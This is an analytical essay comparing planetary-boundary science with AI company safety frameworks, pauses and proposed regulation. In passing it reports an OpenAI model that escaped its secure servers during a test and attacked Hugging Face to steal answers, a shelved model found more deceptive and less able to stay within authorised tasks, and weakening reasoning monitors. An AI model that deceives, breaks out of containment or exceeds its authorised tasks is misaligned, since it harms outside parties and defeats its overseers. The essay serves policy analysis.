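Negotiators had some luck as well. Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont, an American firm with about a quarter of the market, had worked on substitutes and expected to sell them. Outsiders can also check compliance by measuring CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018 American researchers reported that emissions of one banned compound, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Another team traced at least 40 to 60% of the rise to eastern China. China's government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

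The planetary boundary, which Rockström and colleagues proposed when the treaty was 22 years old, did not contribute to this. The ozone case is good evidence that production schedules and trade measures work, but much weaker evidence that publishing a planetary limit changes behavior.

### Limits that oblige nobody to act

Carbon dioxide passed 350 parts per million in about 1988, just before the Montreal Protocol took effect. That level was not proposed as a planetary boundary until 2009, and the concentration has kept rising since. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. No treaty caps the world's use of nitrogen. When the world crosses one of these boundaries, scientists update a chart, and governments decide for themselves whether to respond.

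Part of the reason is that these problems are harder to solve than ozone depletion. Billions of people burn fuel and eat food grown with fertiliser, and for a long time the alternatives cost much more. Frontier AI resembles the ozone case in some ways but not others.

| Condition | CFCs | Carbon dioxide | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Substitutes without the danger | Mostly | Increasingly | Not for the most capable models |
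| Measurable cause | Yes | Yes | Computation yes, abilities only roughly |
| Outsiders can detect a breach | Yes, from the air | Yes, largely | Rarely, without access to the company |
| Cost of staying outside the agreement | Loss of trade | None under the Paris Agreement | No agreement exists |

The small number of AI producers is an advantage, since a regulator could meet with the chief executives of all the leading developers at once. The largest difference from the ozone case is the lack of substitutes. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell other refrigerants to the same customers, but a developer that gives up its most capable model has nothing equivalent to sell.

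### Three years of changes to one policy

Anthropic's framework has the best-documented history of any company's. It has gone through nine versions since September 2023, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) logs the changes. The last column below is a judgment about the effect of those changes.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards weren't ready | – |
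| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI research; required a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds; dropped a fixed safety buffer; stopped treating self-copying as an automatic trigger | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the security standard | Looser |
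| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause; added regular risk reports | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | Reworked the definition of automated research; let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | Slightly stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the definition of automated research; gave fewer staff the full risk reports | Looser |

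In 2024, Anthropic dropped a safety margin of the kind the climate boundary needs. The margin was meant to keep a sixfold gap between the models Anthropic tested and a dangerous one, measured in effective training compute, which also accounts for better training methods. Anthropic removed the number because the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right gap with confidence, and promised informal estimates instead. Planetary scientists faced the same uncertainty but concluded that people should stay at the cautious end of the range.

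Anthropic changed its threshold for self-copying into a "checkpoint", which prompts more tests and preparation but no new safeguards by itself. The company said it had set the original level before it understood the threat well, and it now thought models at that level didn't need the stronger protections. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging its own models.

### When a rival goes ahead

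Under the Montreal Protocol, members cut off trade with a country that kept making CFCs. AI companies' safety frameworks instead let a careful company drop some of its duties when a rival is careless.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism.

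The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose two companies receive equal numbers of dangerous requests. One blocks 99% of them and its rival blocks 80%, so 10.5% get through overall. If the first company relaxes its safeguards and blocks only 97%, the total rises to just 11.5%. The company could call that increase too small to matter, even though three times as many dangerous requests now succeed on its own model. Companies can reasonably reply that determined criminals will use the rival's model anyway, so the strictest safeguards achieve less than these figures suggest.

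Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. In February 2025 the company wrote that its use of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The September revision was stricter in another respect, extending safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the capability levels for AI research.

Anthropic makes different commitments depending on what its competitors are doing. These commitments apply once it has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold for automated AI research.

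| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| At least one such rival can't make the argument, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

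Anthropic falls in the last row if even one rival is careless or if it lacks information. The last row is the most likely to apply because the leading companies are close together and keep much of their work secret. However, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table doesn't cover. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with others, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

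*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole field. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry pace itself, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

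### A threshold met in advance

Meeting either of two conditions crosses the threshold for automated research. A model meets the first if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen over an extended period without such help. It also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and that the trend would likely lead to further acceleration.

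Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, computation and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the pace, the yearly gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. At *a* times the normal pace, it is 9<sup>*a*</sup>-fold.

METR tried to measure *a*. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examined internal data on performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team's central estimate was about 2, but it depended heavily on how they analysed the tests.

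| Estimate | Acceleration | Yearly gain, if 9-fold is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of METR's range | 1.1 | 11-fold |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2.0 | 81-fold |
| High end of METR's range | 2.9 | 585-fold |

The range includes both almost no acceleration and far more than the threshold. METR also tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the causes add together, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Progress at twice the old pace would then be about 1.7 times as fast as without AI, short of the doubling that the policy requires.

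In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed at that point.

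The threshold was 2 and the estimate was 1.97, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody could say which side of the threshold the company was on. The cautious rule that Rockström and colleagues used would have counted the threshold as crossed.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to disclose risks to investors. In its original filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened once and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this on forecasts for future models and the overall pace of its research, not on anything it had seen in current models. On 9 November, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it didn't consider that model to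 have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading.

Acting on a forecast makes sense here because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Governments likewise limited CFCs in 1987 before they were sure what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. But the evidence on CFCs was public, and other chemists could check it. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models, so outsiders know the company's conclusion but can't test the reasoning. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

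Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. The policy commits it to ambitious security research, to recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for sabotage, to systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and to risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had completed one item, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, in October, nearly three months ahead of its target.

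Outside review can expose a weak argument without changing the decision. METR wrote in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, in the August report, the company conceded versions of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged.

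### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's framework comes closer to an automatic stop. Its 2025 version sets two levels for each tracked danger, "High" and "Critical". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from that year, objected that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond at the Critical level. But the framework required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, a stronger default than anything Anthropic now promises.

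That level became relevant in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI's account of Astra's development describes a two-week pause in certain training after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training.

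OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with additional protections. The company now encrypts saved copies of the model during training and requires it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. OpenAI also monitors the model's written reasoning, but it reported that such monitoring works substantially less well than it did with an earlier model, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. The company still judged the safeguards sufficient. When a developer can end a pause once it is satisfied with its own safeguards, the effect of the pause depends heavily on how strict the developer's standards are.

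A few weeks later, on 28 September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is the clearest case of a frontier developer withholding a finished model because of how it behaved. Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, so they can't say whether the same standard would stop the next one.

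On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Staff would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

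In October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that it would not pace itself unless the whole industry did. The November measures partly contradict that prediction, and the published framework did not require them.

Their effect is probably small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, the six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

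A six-week pause in pretraining can set research back by only a few days, because researchers carry on with the models they already have. If the new model would have made their research 6% faster, being without it for 42 days loses them roughly 2.5 days of progress. The setback would be much larger if the new model were a large improvement, or if the company stopped its research too.

The waiting period does more, because it applies to every new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

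| Wait before each new model is used for research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He had described Amodei's plan as slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but now thinks slowing to 85 is a closer description. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland agrees that a pause by one country can't last long, but would start one as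 soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

The comparison with fog makes sense only if risk rises sharply past some point. That may be true of self-improving AI. If so, a delay of days is of little use unless the company uses it to locate that point or build better safeguards. Six extra weeks of security work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. That depends on what Anthropic gets done by January, which outsiders can judge only if it publishes the results.

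### Enforcement from outside

The US government has shown that it can stop a company quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Officials took these steps even though an executive order that month had called only for voluntary pre-release access to models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice. In November *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework.

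Anthropic's framework has published thresholds that the company can decide not to act on, whereas the government acted forcefully without a published threshold. A developer can't prepare for a limit it doesn't know, and other companies can't learn from a decision whose reasons are secret. In his essay, Amodei calls for a government power to block both releases and internal training, under a defined process that would prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but expects disputes over individual cases, because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

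The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the internal controls that the auditors will check are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

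Congress is considering stronger measures. In December, the newsletter Transformer compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
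| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If the length of tasks the best AI models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would by then be 32 times what it is today. The Montreal Protocol took effect 15 months after governments signed it, but CFC production was growing more slowly than AI capabilities are now.

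Enforcing companies' own promises gives them a reason to promise less. California's SB 53, for example, lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its published framework. Companies have responded by separating their legal duties from their wider policies. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements in California and the EU, and said that its older framework includes internal practices that go further (OpenAI, 2026). If these more ambitious practices stay outside the documents that regulators enforce, companies will be able to abandon them more easily than their enforceable promises.

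### Telling learning from retreat

Limits have to change as evidence improves. The nitrogen boundary rose from 35 to 62 million tonnes, and the CFC schedule went from a 50% cut to a ban. But a company under pressure can also describe a broken promise as an improvement. Four questions help to tell the difference:

1. Does the reason for the change concern the danger itself, or the cost of compliance and the behaviour of rivals?
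2. Was the old limit about to force an expensive decision?
3. Can outsiders still tell when somebody breaks the new rule?
4. If the new rule had applied to past decisions, which would have come out differently, and do they all favour the company?

The nitrogen revision does well. De Vries's group based it on evidence about harm. The new limit is as easy to check as the old one, and the world exceeded both. None of the researchers would have profited from a looser limit.

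Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework does badly. The company dropped its promise to pause because competitors might not do the same, which is not evidence that its models are less dangerous. It made the change two weeks after writing that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Anyone could have checked whether the company had paused, but deciding whether it has made a "strong argument" for safety requires judgment. The new risk reports improve disclosure but don't replace the promise. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, but the change still weakens Anthropic's commitment.

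The July 2026 revision is harder to judge. Anthropic considered a case in which AI dramatically speeds up research while other sources of progress dwindle. If progress without AI would have fallen to half its normal pace, and AI doubled it, the company would be moving at its normal pace. Under version 3.4, that doesn't count as crossing the threshold. The reason is sound, because the threshold is meant to detect self-sustaining feedback, and a steady pace is not a sign of that. The timing looks more questionable, since the change took effect a week before the date on which METR thinks the threshold may already have been crossed. But Anthropic published the change with its reasons, and four months later declared the narrower threshold met. This is evidence against the suspicion that it rewrote the definition to avoid a crossing.

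These questions are easier to answer if the procedure treats tightening a limit differently from loosening it. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments can tighten a schedule by a vote, but a country that wants an exemption has to apply for a stated quantity and justify it. Rich countries agreed to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005. American strawberry growers received exemptions year by year after that, and the permitted amounts shrank almost to nothing over the next decade.

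An AI company could likewise let stricter rules take effect at once, but delay looser ones by six months and require approval from someone who doesn't profit from them. Under that rule, Anthropic's promise to pause would have stayed in force until late August 2026 and covered the July models that METR thought might have crossed the threshold.

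## Silicon Boundaries: a planetary boundaries framework for AI

The thresholds in company safety frameworks mostly apply to one model at a time. They can't catch harm that builds up from everyone's use of AI together, such as job losses or declining trust, just as one farm's fertiliser records don't show whether a river basin is overloaded. In March 2026 Jakob Thomä and Ben Caldecott proposed a set of limits for this wider harm, explicitly modelled on the planetary boundaries. Thomä co-founded the research organisation Theia Finance Labs, and Caldecott directs the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group. Both have spent their careers working out what environmental limits mean for investors.

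### Nine categories and no numbers

The Silicon Boundaries framework defines a boundary as a threshold at which AI and related technologies, including social media, robotics and quantum computing, contribute so much to social instability that this outweighs their benefits. According to the framework, crossing a boundary can set off abrupt and sometimes irreversible change.

| Category | Boundaries listed | Example |
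|---|---|---|
| Information integrity and shared reality | 6 | AI agents that pose as people |
| Social cohesion and connectedness | 5 | Screens that replace time with other people |
| Political stability | 4 | Micro-targeted manipulation |
| Economic participation and distributional stability | 5 | Workers whose skills lose their value |
| Physical and mental health | 5 | Addictive design |
| Safety, security and the state's monopoly on violence | 6 | Help with biological and chemical weapons |
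| Financial stability and capital misallocation | 3 | Too much investment in computing |
| Rights, consent and human dignity | 6 | AI systems that nobody can switch off |
| Environmental sustainability | 5 | Energy and water used by data centres |

The March report mentions "over thirty" individual boundaries, but the items it lists already add up to 45, the same number now given on the programme's page, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*. Some boundaries overlap. Harm to young people appears under both social cohesion and health, so anyone adding up breaches might count it twice. Nordhaus and colleagues objected to the nitrogen boundary because of similar double counting.

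No boundary has a number yet. One chart in the report shows 1.5°C of warming next to three question marks, with screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power as possible measures. Thomä and Caldecott left definitions and thresholds to the next version, and in early December 2026 the programme's page still described the thresholds as work in progress. The programme is due to last three years and includes expert scoring of indicators, so numbers may follow. But an early guess would have been useful. Rockström and colleagues published seven numbers at the outset, which let other researchers show that the nitrogen limit was too low to feed people.

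The framework's first use on a company gives the direction of effects but not their size. Caldecott (2026), in *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?*, reports that the company's business directly touches 20 of the 45 boundaries. It may ease pressure on four, add pressure to eight and do some of both on the other eight. For example, Anthropic refuses to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, but Claude's answers give people less reason to visit the publishers whose work it draws on. The accompanying charts are labelled as illustrations, not estimates. Without sizes, a tally like this gives a small loss of web traffic the same weight as a small chance of a catastrophe.

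### The Silicon Bubble

Thomä and Caldecott also argue that investors may be paying for computing capacity that society will not allow companies to use. They adapted the idea from fossil fuels. The think tank Carbon Tracker had calculated that, to limit warming to 2°C, the world could emit only another 565 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, and that burning all reserves of coal, oil and gas would emit about five times as much. If governments enforced that budget, most of the reserves would be "stranded", meaning they could not be burned, and the companies that owned them would be worth less than investors thought.

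Thomä and Caldecott cite a Morgan Stanley estimate of $2.9 trillion in spending on data centres from 2025 to 2028. They estimate that markets expect technology companies to provide more than two-thirds of all growth in stock market earnings over five years.

But nobody can calculate the size of this bubble without a budget for computation, and such a budget may not exist. A tonne of coal releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, whereas the harm from a computer chip depends on its use. Thomä and Caldecott accept this and suggest that society might limit computing for personal consumption while expanding it for health care. A data centre barred from running addictive chatbots could run medical research instead, and its owners would lose money only if the permitted customers paid less. Thomä and Caldecott also allow for a "Goldilocks" outcome, in which the technology's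 benefits more than offset its harms and there is no lasting bubble.

The investors' perspective also affects the shape of the safe operating space. *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) gives the space a lower edge as well as an upper one. Below the lower edge, society forgoes benefits, and "capital built for more use is stranded". Forgone medical treatment is a good reason for a lower edge, but stranded capital is a poor one, because each new data centre would raise the amount of AI that society is supposed to use. If companies built enough data centres, the lower edge could rise above the upper one.

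### Is a break-even point a threshold?

In the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's press release *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), Thomä says the crucial difference from planetary boundaries is that social thresholds move outwards when regulation, education and institutions improve, and inwards when these weaken. Climate, by contrast, has what he calls "relatively clear physical thresholds" at 1.5 degrees, 2 degrees and the point at which ice sheets become unstable.

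Only the ice sheets belong on that list, because governments negotiated the other two figures. The contrast therefore leaves out the 2009 distinction between a threshold in a system and a limit that people choose. Thomae and Caldecott blur that distinction further in an opinion piece for IPE, a magazine for pension investors, where they describe boundaries, including the planet's, as the points at which a system "breaks". The 2009 boundaries lie well short of any such point. They can move with social response too, because the right distance depends partly on how well societies can cope.

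However, people might be able to change how much disinformation a democracy can withstand, while no law can change the temperature at which an ice sheet melts. That makes a social limit harder to enforce than a physical one, because a company can always argue that society has become more resilient and the limit should rise.

A deeper problem with the definition is that a break-even point isn't a threshold in the 2009 sense. Suppose each unit of AI use brings society a benefit of 4. Instability causes no harm up to 3 units of use, and beyond that, *x* units cause a harm of (*x* − 3)².

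| Possible boundary | AI use | Benefit | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Further use would do more harm than good | 5 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Total harm equals total benefit | 9 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

Nothing abrupt happens at 3, 5 or 9, and the published definitions fit all three. In the press release, Caldecott first defines a Silicon Boundary as the point at which AI "begins to erode" something society needs, which is 3, and then as the point where costs start to outweigh benefits, which could be 5 or 9. At 9, society would be no better off than if it had never used AI. If there were an abrupt change at 7 and it did enough damage, harm would overtake benefit at that same point, and the boundary would have no safety margin.

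Counting benefits also lets the boundary move as benefits grow. If each unit of AI use became worth 8 instead of 4, total harm would equal total benefit at about 13.3 units, and society would tolerate nearly three times as much instability. Rockström and colleagues wanted to estimate a safe space instead of managing side effects in this way. Comparing AI's benefits with each of the 45 harms separately also counts the benefits 45 times. If the benefits are 100 and each harm is 10, no single harm outweighs the benefits, but the harms total 450.

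Cost-benefit analysis can still be a reasonable way to choose a limit, but the result is a policy choice. Caldecott has begun to map the values involved. His note for investors asks fifteen two-sided questions, such as whether to slow progress at the frontier. There are 32,768 possible combinations of answers, and he groups the common ones into seven outlooks, from "safety first" to "growth first". But the questions are for investors, who are a minority of the people exposed to the harm.

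### What one boundary would need

Information integrity is a good category to test because economists have described how it could reach a tipping point. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community whose members need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own circumstances. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own program and may also write up the solution for others. If an AI agent gives her the fix, she saves the effort, but the write-up never appears. Each person is better off at first, while the general knowledge everyone relies on slowly goes out of date.

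General knowledge also makes learning more worthwhile. Below a critical stock of knowledge, people learn less, which shrinks the stock and makes learning even less worthwhile. If AI advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response, the model has no stable state with a high level of knowledge.

A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how to turn this into a boundary. Say the stock of general knowledge is 100 units and a tenth of it goes out of date each year. People add 10 units a year, so the stock holds steady. If the stock falls below 40, most people give up on learning, and the total added drops to 2 units a year.

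| Yearly contributions while people keep learning | Where the stock settles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 6 | 60 |
| 4.1 | 41 |
| 3.9 | 20, because people give up once the stock is below 40 |

The system threshold is 4 contributions a year. Contributions make a better control variable than the stock because the stock responds slowly. If contributions suddenly fell to 3, the stock would take 19 years to drop below 40, and until then people could still prevent the collapse by contributing more.

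Nobody knows when people would really give up. If experts thought it would happen at a stock between 30 and 60, the threshold for contributions would lie between 3 and 6 a year, or 30 to 60% of their level before AI chatbots. This range is the zone of uncertainty, and the 2009 rule would put the limit at its cautious end, so contributions should not fall below 60% of that level.

They are hard to measure. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity has declined on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and on parts of Wikipedia that ChatGPT can replace. But a count of posts gives a repeated beginner's question the same weight as a new discovery and misses anything people now share elsewhere. The model's results also depend on how much people reduce their effort when AI improves, which probably varies a lot. According to the MIT Stone Center, in professions with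 compulsory training, AI would erode knowledge but not eliminate it.

A regulator could instead measure the accuracy of AI advice, which is easier to test. In the model, society does best at an intermediate level of accuracy, and the best policy is a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. The cap would mean giving a patient worse advice than the system could provide, to protect knowledge that other people will need later. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, offers another candidate. Its model has a threshold in how quickly an AI system that pools people's beliefs updates itself.

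A less painful option is to improve how people share knowledge. This always helps in the 2026 model of knowledge collapse. In the simple example, if better libraries and forums kept learning worthwhile until the stock fell to 20, the threshold would drop from 4 contributions a year to 2. This supports Thomä's claim that society can push a boundary outwards.

All this work would specify only one of the six boundaries in the category, and the others may have no threshold. For example, if 5% of accounts are AI agents posing as people, a conversation with ten random accounts has a 40% chance of including at least one, and at 10% the chance is 65%. Trust may decline gradually as the share grows, in which case people would have to decide how much deception to accept.

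### The frontier as a forbidden zone

Stephanie Wakefield, a geographer at Florida Atlantic University, thinks AI policy has already borrowed too much from planetary boundaries. In *Frontier Panic*, Wakefield (2026) argues that people in both fields imagine a catastrophe beyond a threshold, appoint experts to watch it and demand that everyone else slow down. In a 2010 talk, Rockström compared the planet to a man at the edge of Victoria Falls who ought to stay behind a fence upstream, but Wakefield points out that people travel from around the world to stand at that edge.

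The essay contrasts this attitude with the work of C.S. Holling, the ecologist who developed the idea of resilience in the 1970s. Holling treated disturbance and abrupt change as normal in living systems. In Wakefield's account, resilience only later came to mean keeping a system inside a safe operating space. Wakefield accepts that AI carries real risks and does not object to all control, but worries that a few companies and safety organisations will turn an open technology into a service they administer, and will decide in humanity's name what AI may become.

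The strongest part of this argument concerns what limits prevent people from learning. People find out what a new technology is good for by using it in ways its makers didn't expect. A limit based on forecasts of harm prevents some of these discoveries along with the harm, and nobody can identify the discoveries that were lost. The experts who set the limit therefore never have to answer for the loss, and they keep their authority whether or not the danger was real. A break-even calculation also leaves these discoveries out, since it includes only the benefits that somebody has foreseen.

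Wakefield is less convincing in treating stories of rogue models, like climate campaigners' images of a submerged Miami, as catastrophes that have not happened. The essay itself opens with a real incident from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's secure servers during an internal test and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. Unlike visitors to Victoria Falls, who can see the edge and mostly risk their own lives, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment.

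The incident shows that a model can harm outsiders without anyone intending it. It doesn't show that a catastrophe is near or that a threshold exists. Archer (2026) rejects the language of rebellion in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* but agrees that the systems pose risks. Hugging Face needs the same protection whether or not the model's behavior counts as rebellion.

The incident also gives Wakefield some support, because the experts' own controls failed. It is a better argument for isolating tests properly than for stopping at some level of ability. Yet it has encouraged proposals of the kind Wakefield fears. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that people at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, were discussing limits on how smart a language model may be, and partly attributes the urgency there to the incident. Such a cap would be a forbidden zone in the full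 sense, unlike most capability thresholds, where a developer can usually continue with stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

Holling's view of disturbance also suggests a compromise. Regulators could leave people free to experiment where failures are small and reversible, and save the strictest limits for experiments whose failures would spread to others.

### AI's own energy and water

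Other proposals apply planetary boundaries to AI more literally and would keep the energy, water and materials it consumes within the existing nine limits. More than 90 organisations signed the Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds* (2025), a statement demanding that AI systems be compatible with planetary boundaries. A white paper described in the Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *New White Paper Calls on AI Hyperscalers to Align with Planetary Limits* (2026) goes further and says that AI from the companies running the largest data centres should help society return to those limits.

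These proposals address a different problem from the one that divides Wakefield from AI safety researchers. A data centre's power source does not determine what it is used for, and one running entirely on clean power could still be used to flood the internet with fake accounts. Of the nine Silicon Boundaries categories, only environmental sustainability overlaps with these proposals.

The environmental proposals have an advantage because scientists already measure carbon dioxide and water use, but the proposals lack a rule for AI's share. Thomä and Caldecott expect digital services to add less than 0.1°C to global warming, though the local effects could be significant. Caldecott cites a gas-powered campus in West Virginia, reportedly being built for Anthropic, whose proposed permit would allow emissions of about 11 million tons a year. That is less than a thousandth of the world's emissions,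 so the climate boundary alone isn't enough to judge whether the campus is acceptable. Companies would also have to publish their figures. Caldecott found no figures for Anthropic's energy use, emissions or water use in its publications or its stock market filing.

Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, proposes "planet-centred AI", in which developers treat ecological limits as design constraints from the start. One reason is that greater use can cancel or outweigh efficiency gains. Self-driving technology cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by an average of 21%, but it also makes travel easier. Driving about 27% further would erase the saving (1 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.27), and estimates of the extra travel range from 2 to 47%. Once manufacturing and infrastructure are included, self-driving electric vehicles may emit about 8% more than ordinary ones. Self-driving would therefore count as progress under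 an efficiency standard for each car, but not under a limit on total emissions. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) examines whether an updated version of the model behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* could trace computing's effects across the whole economy.
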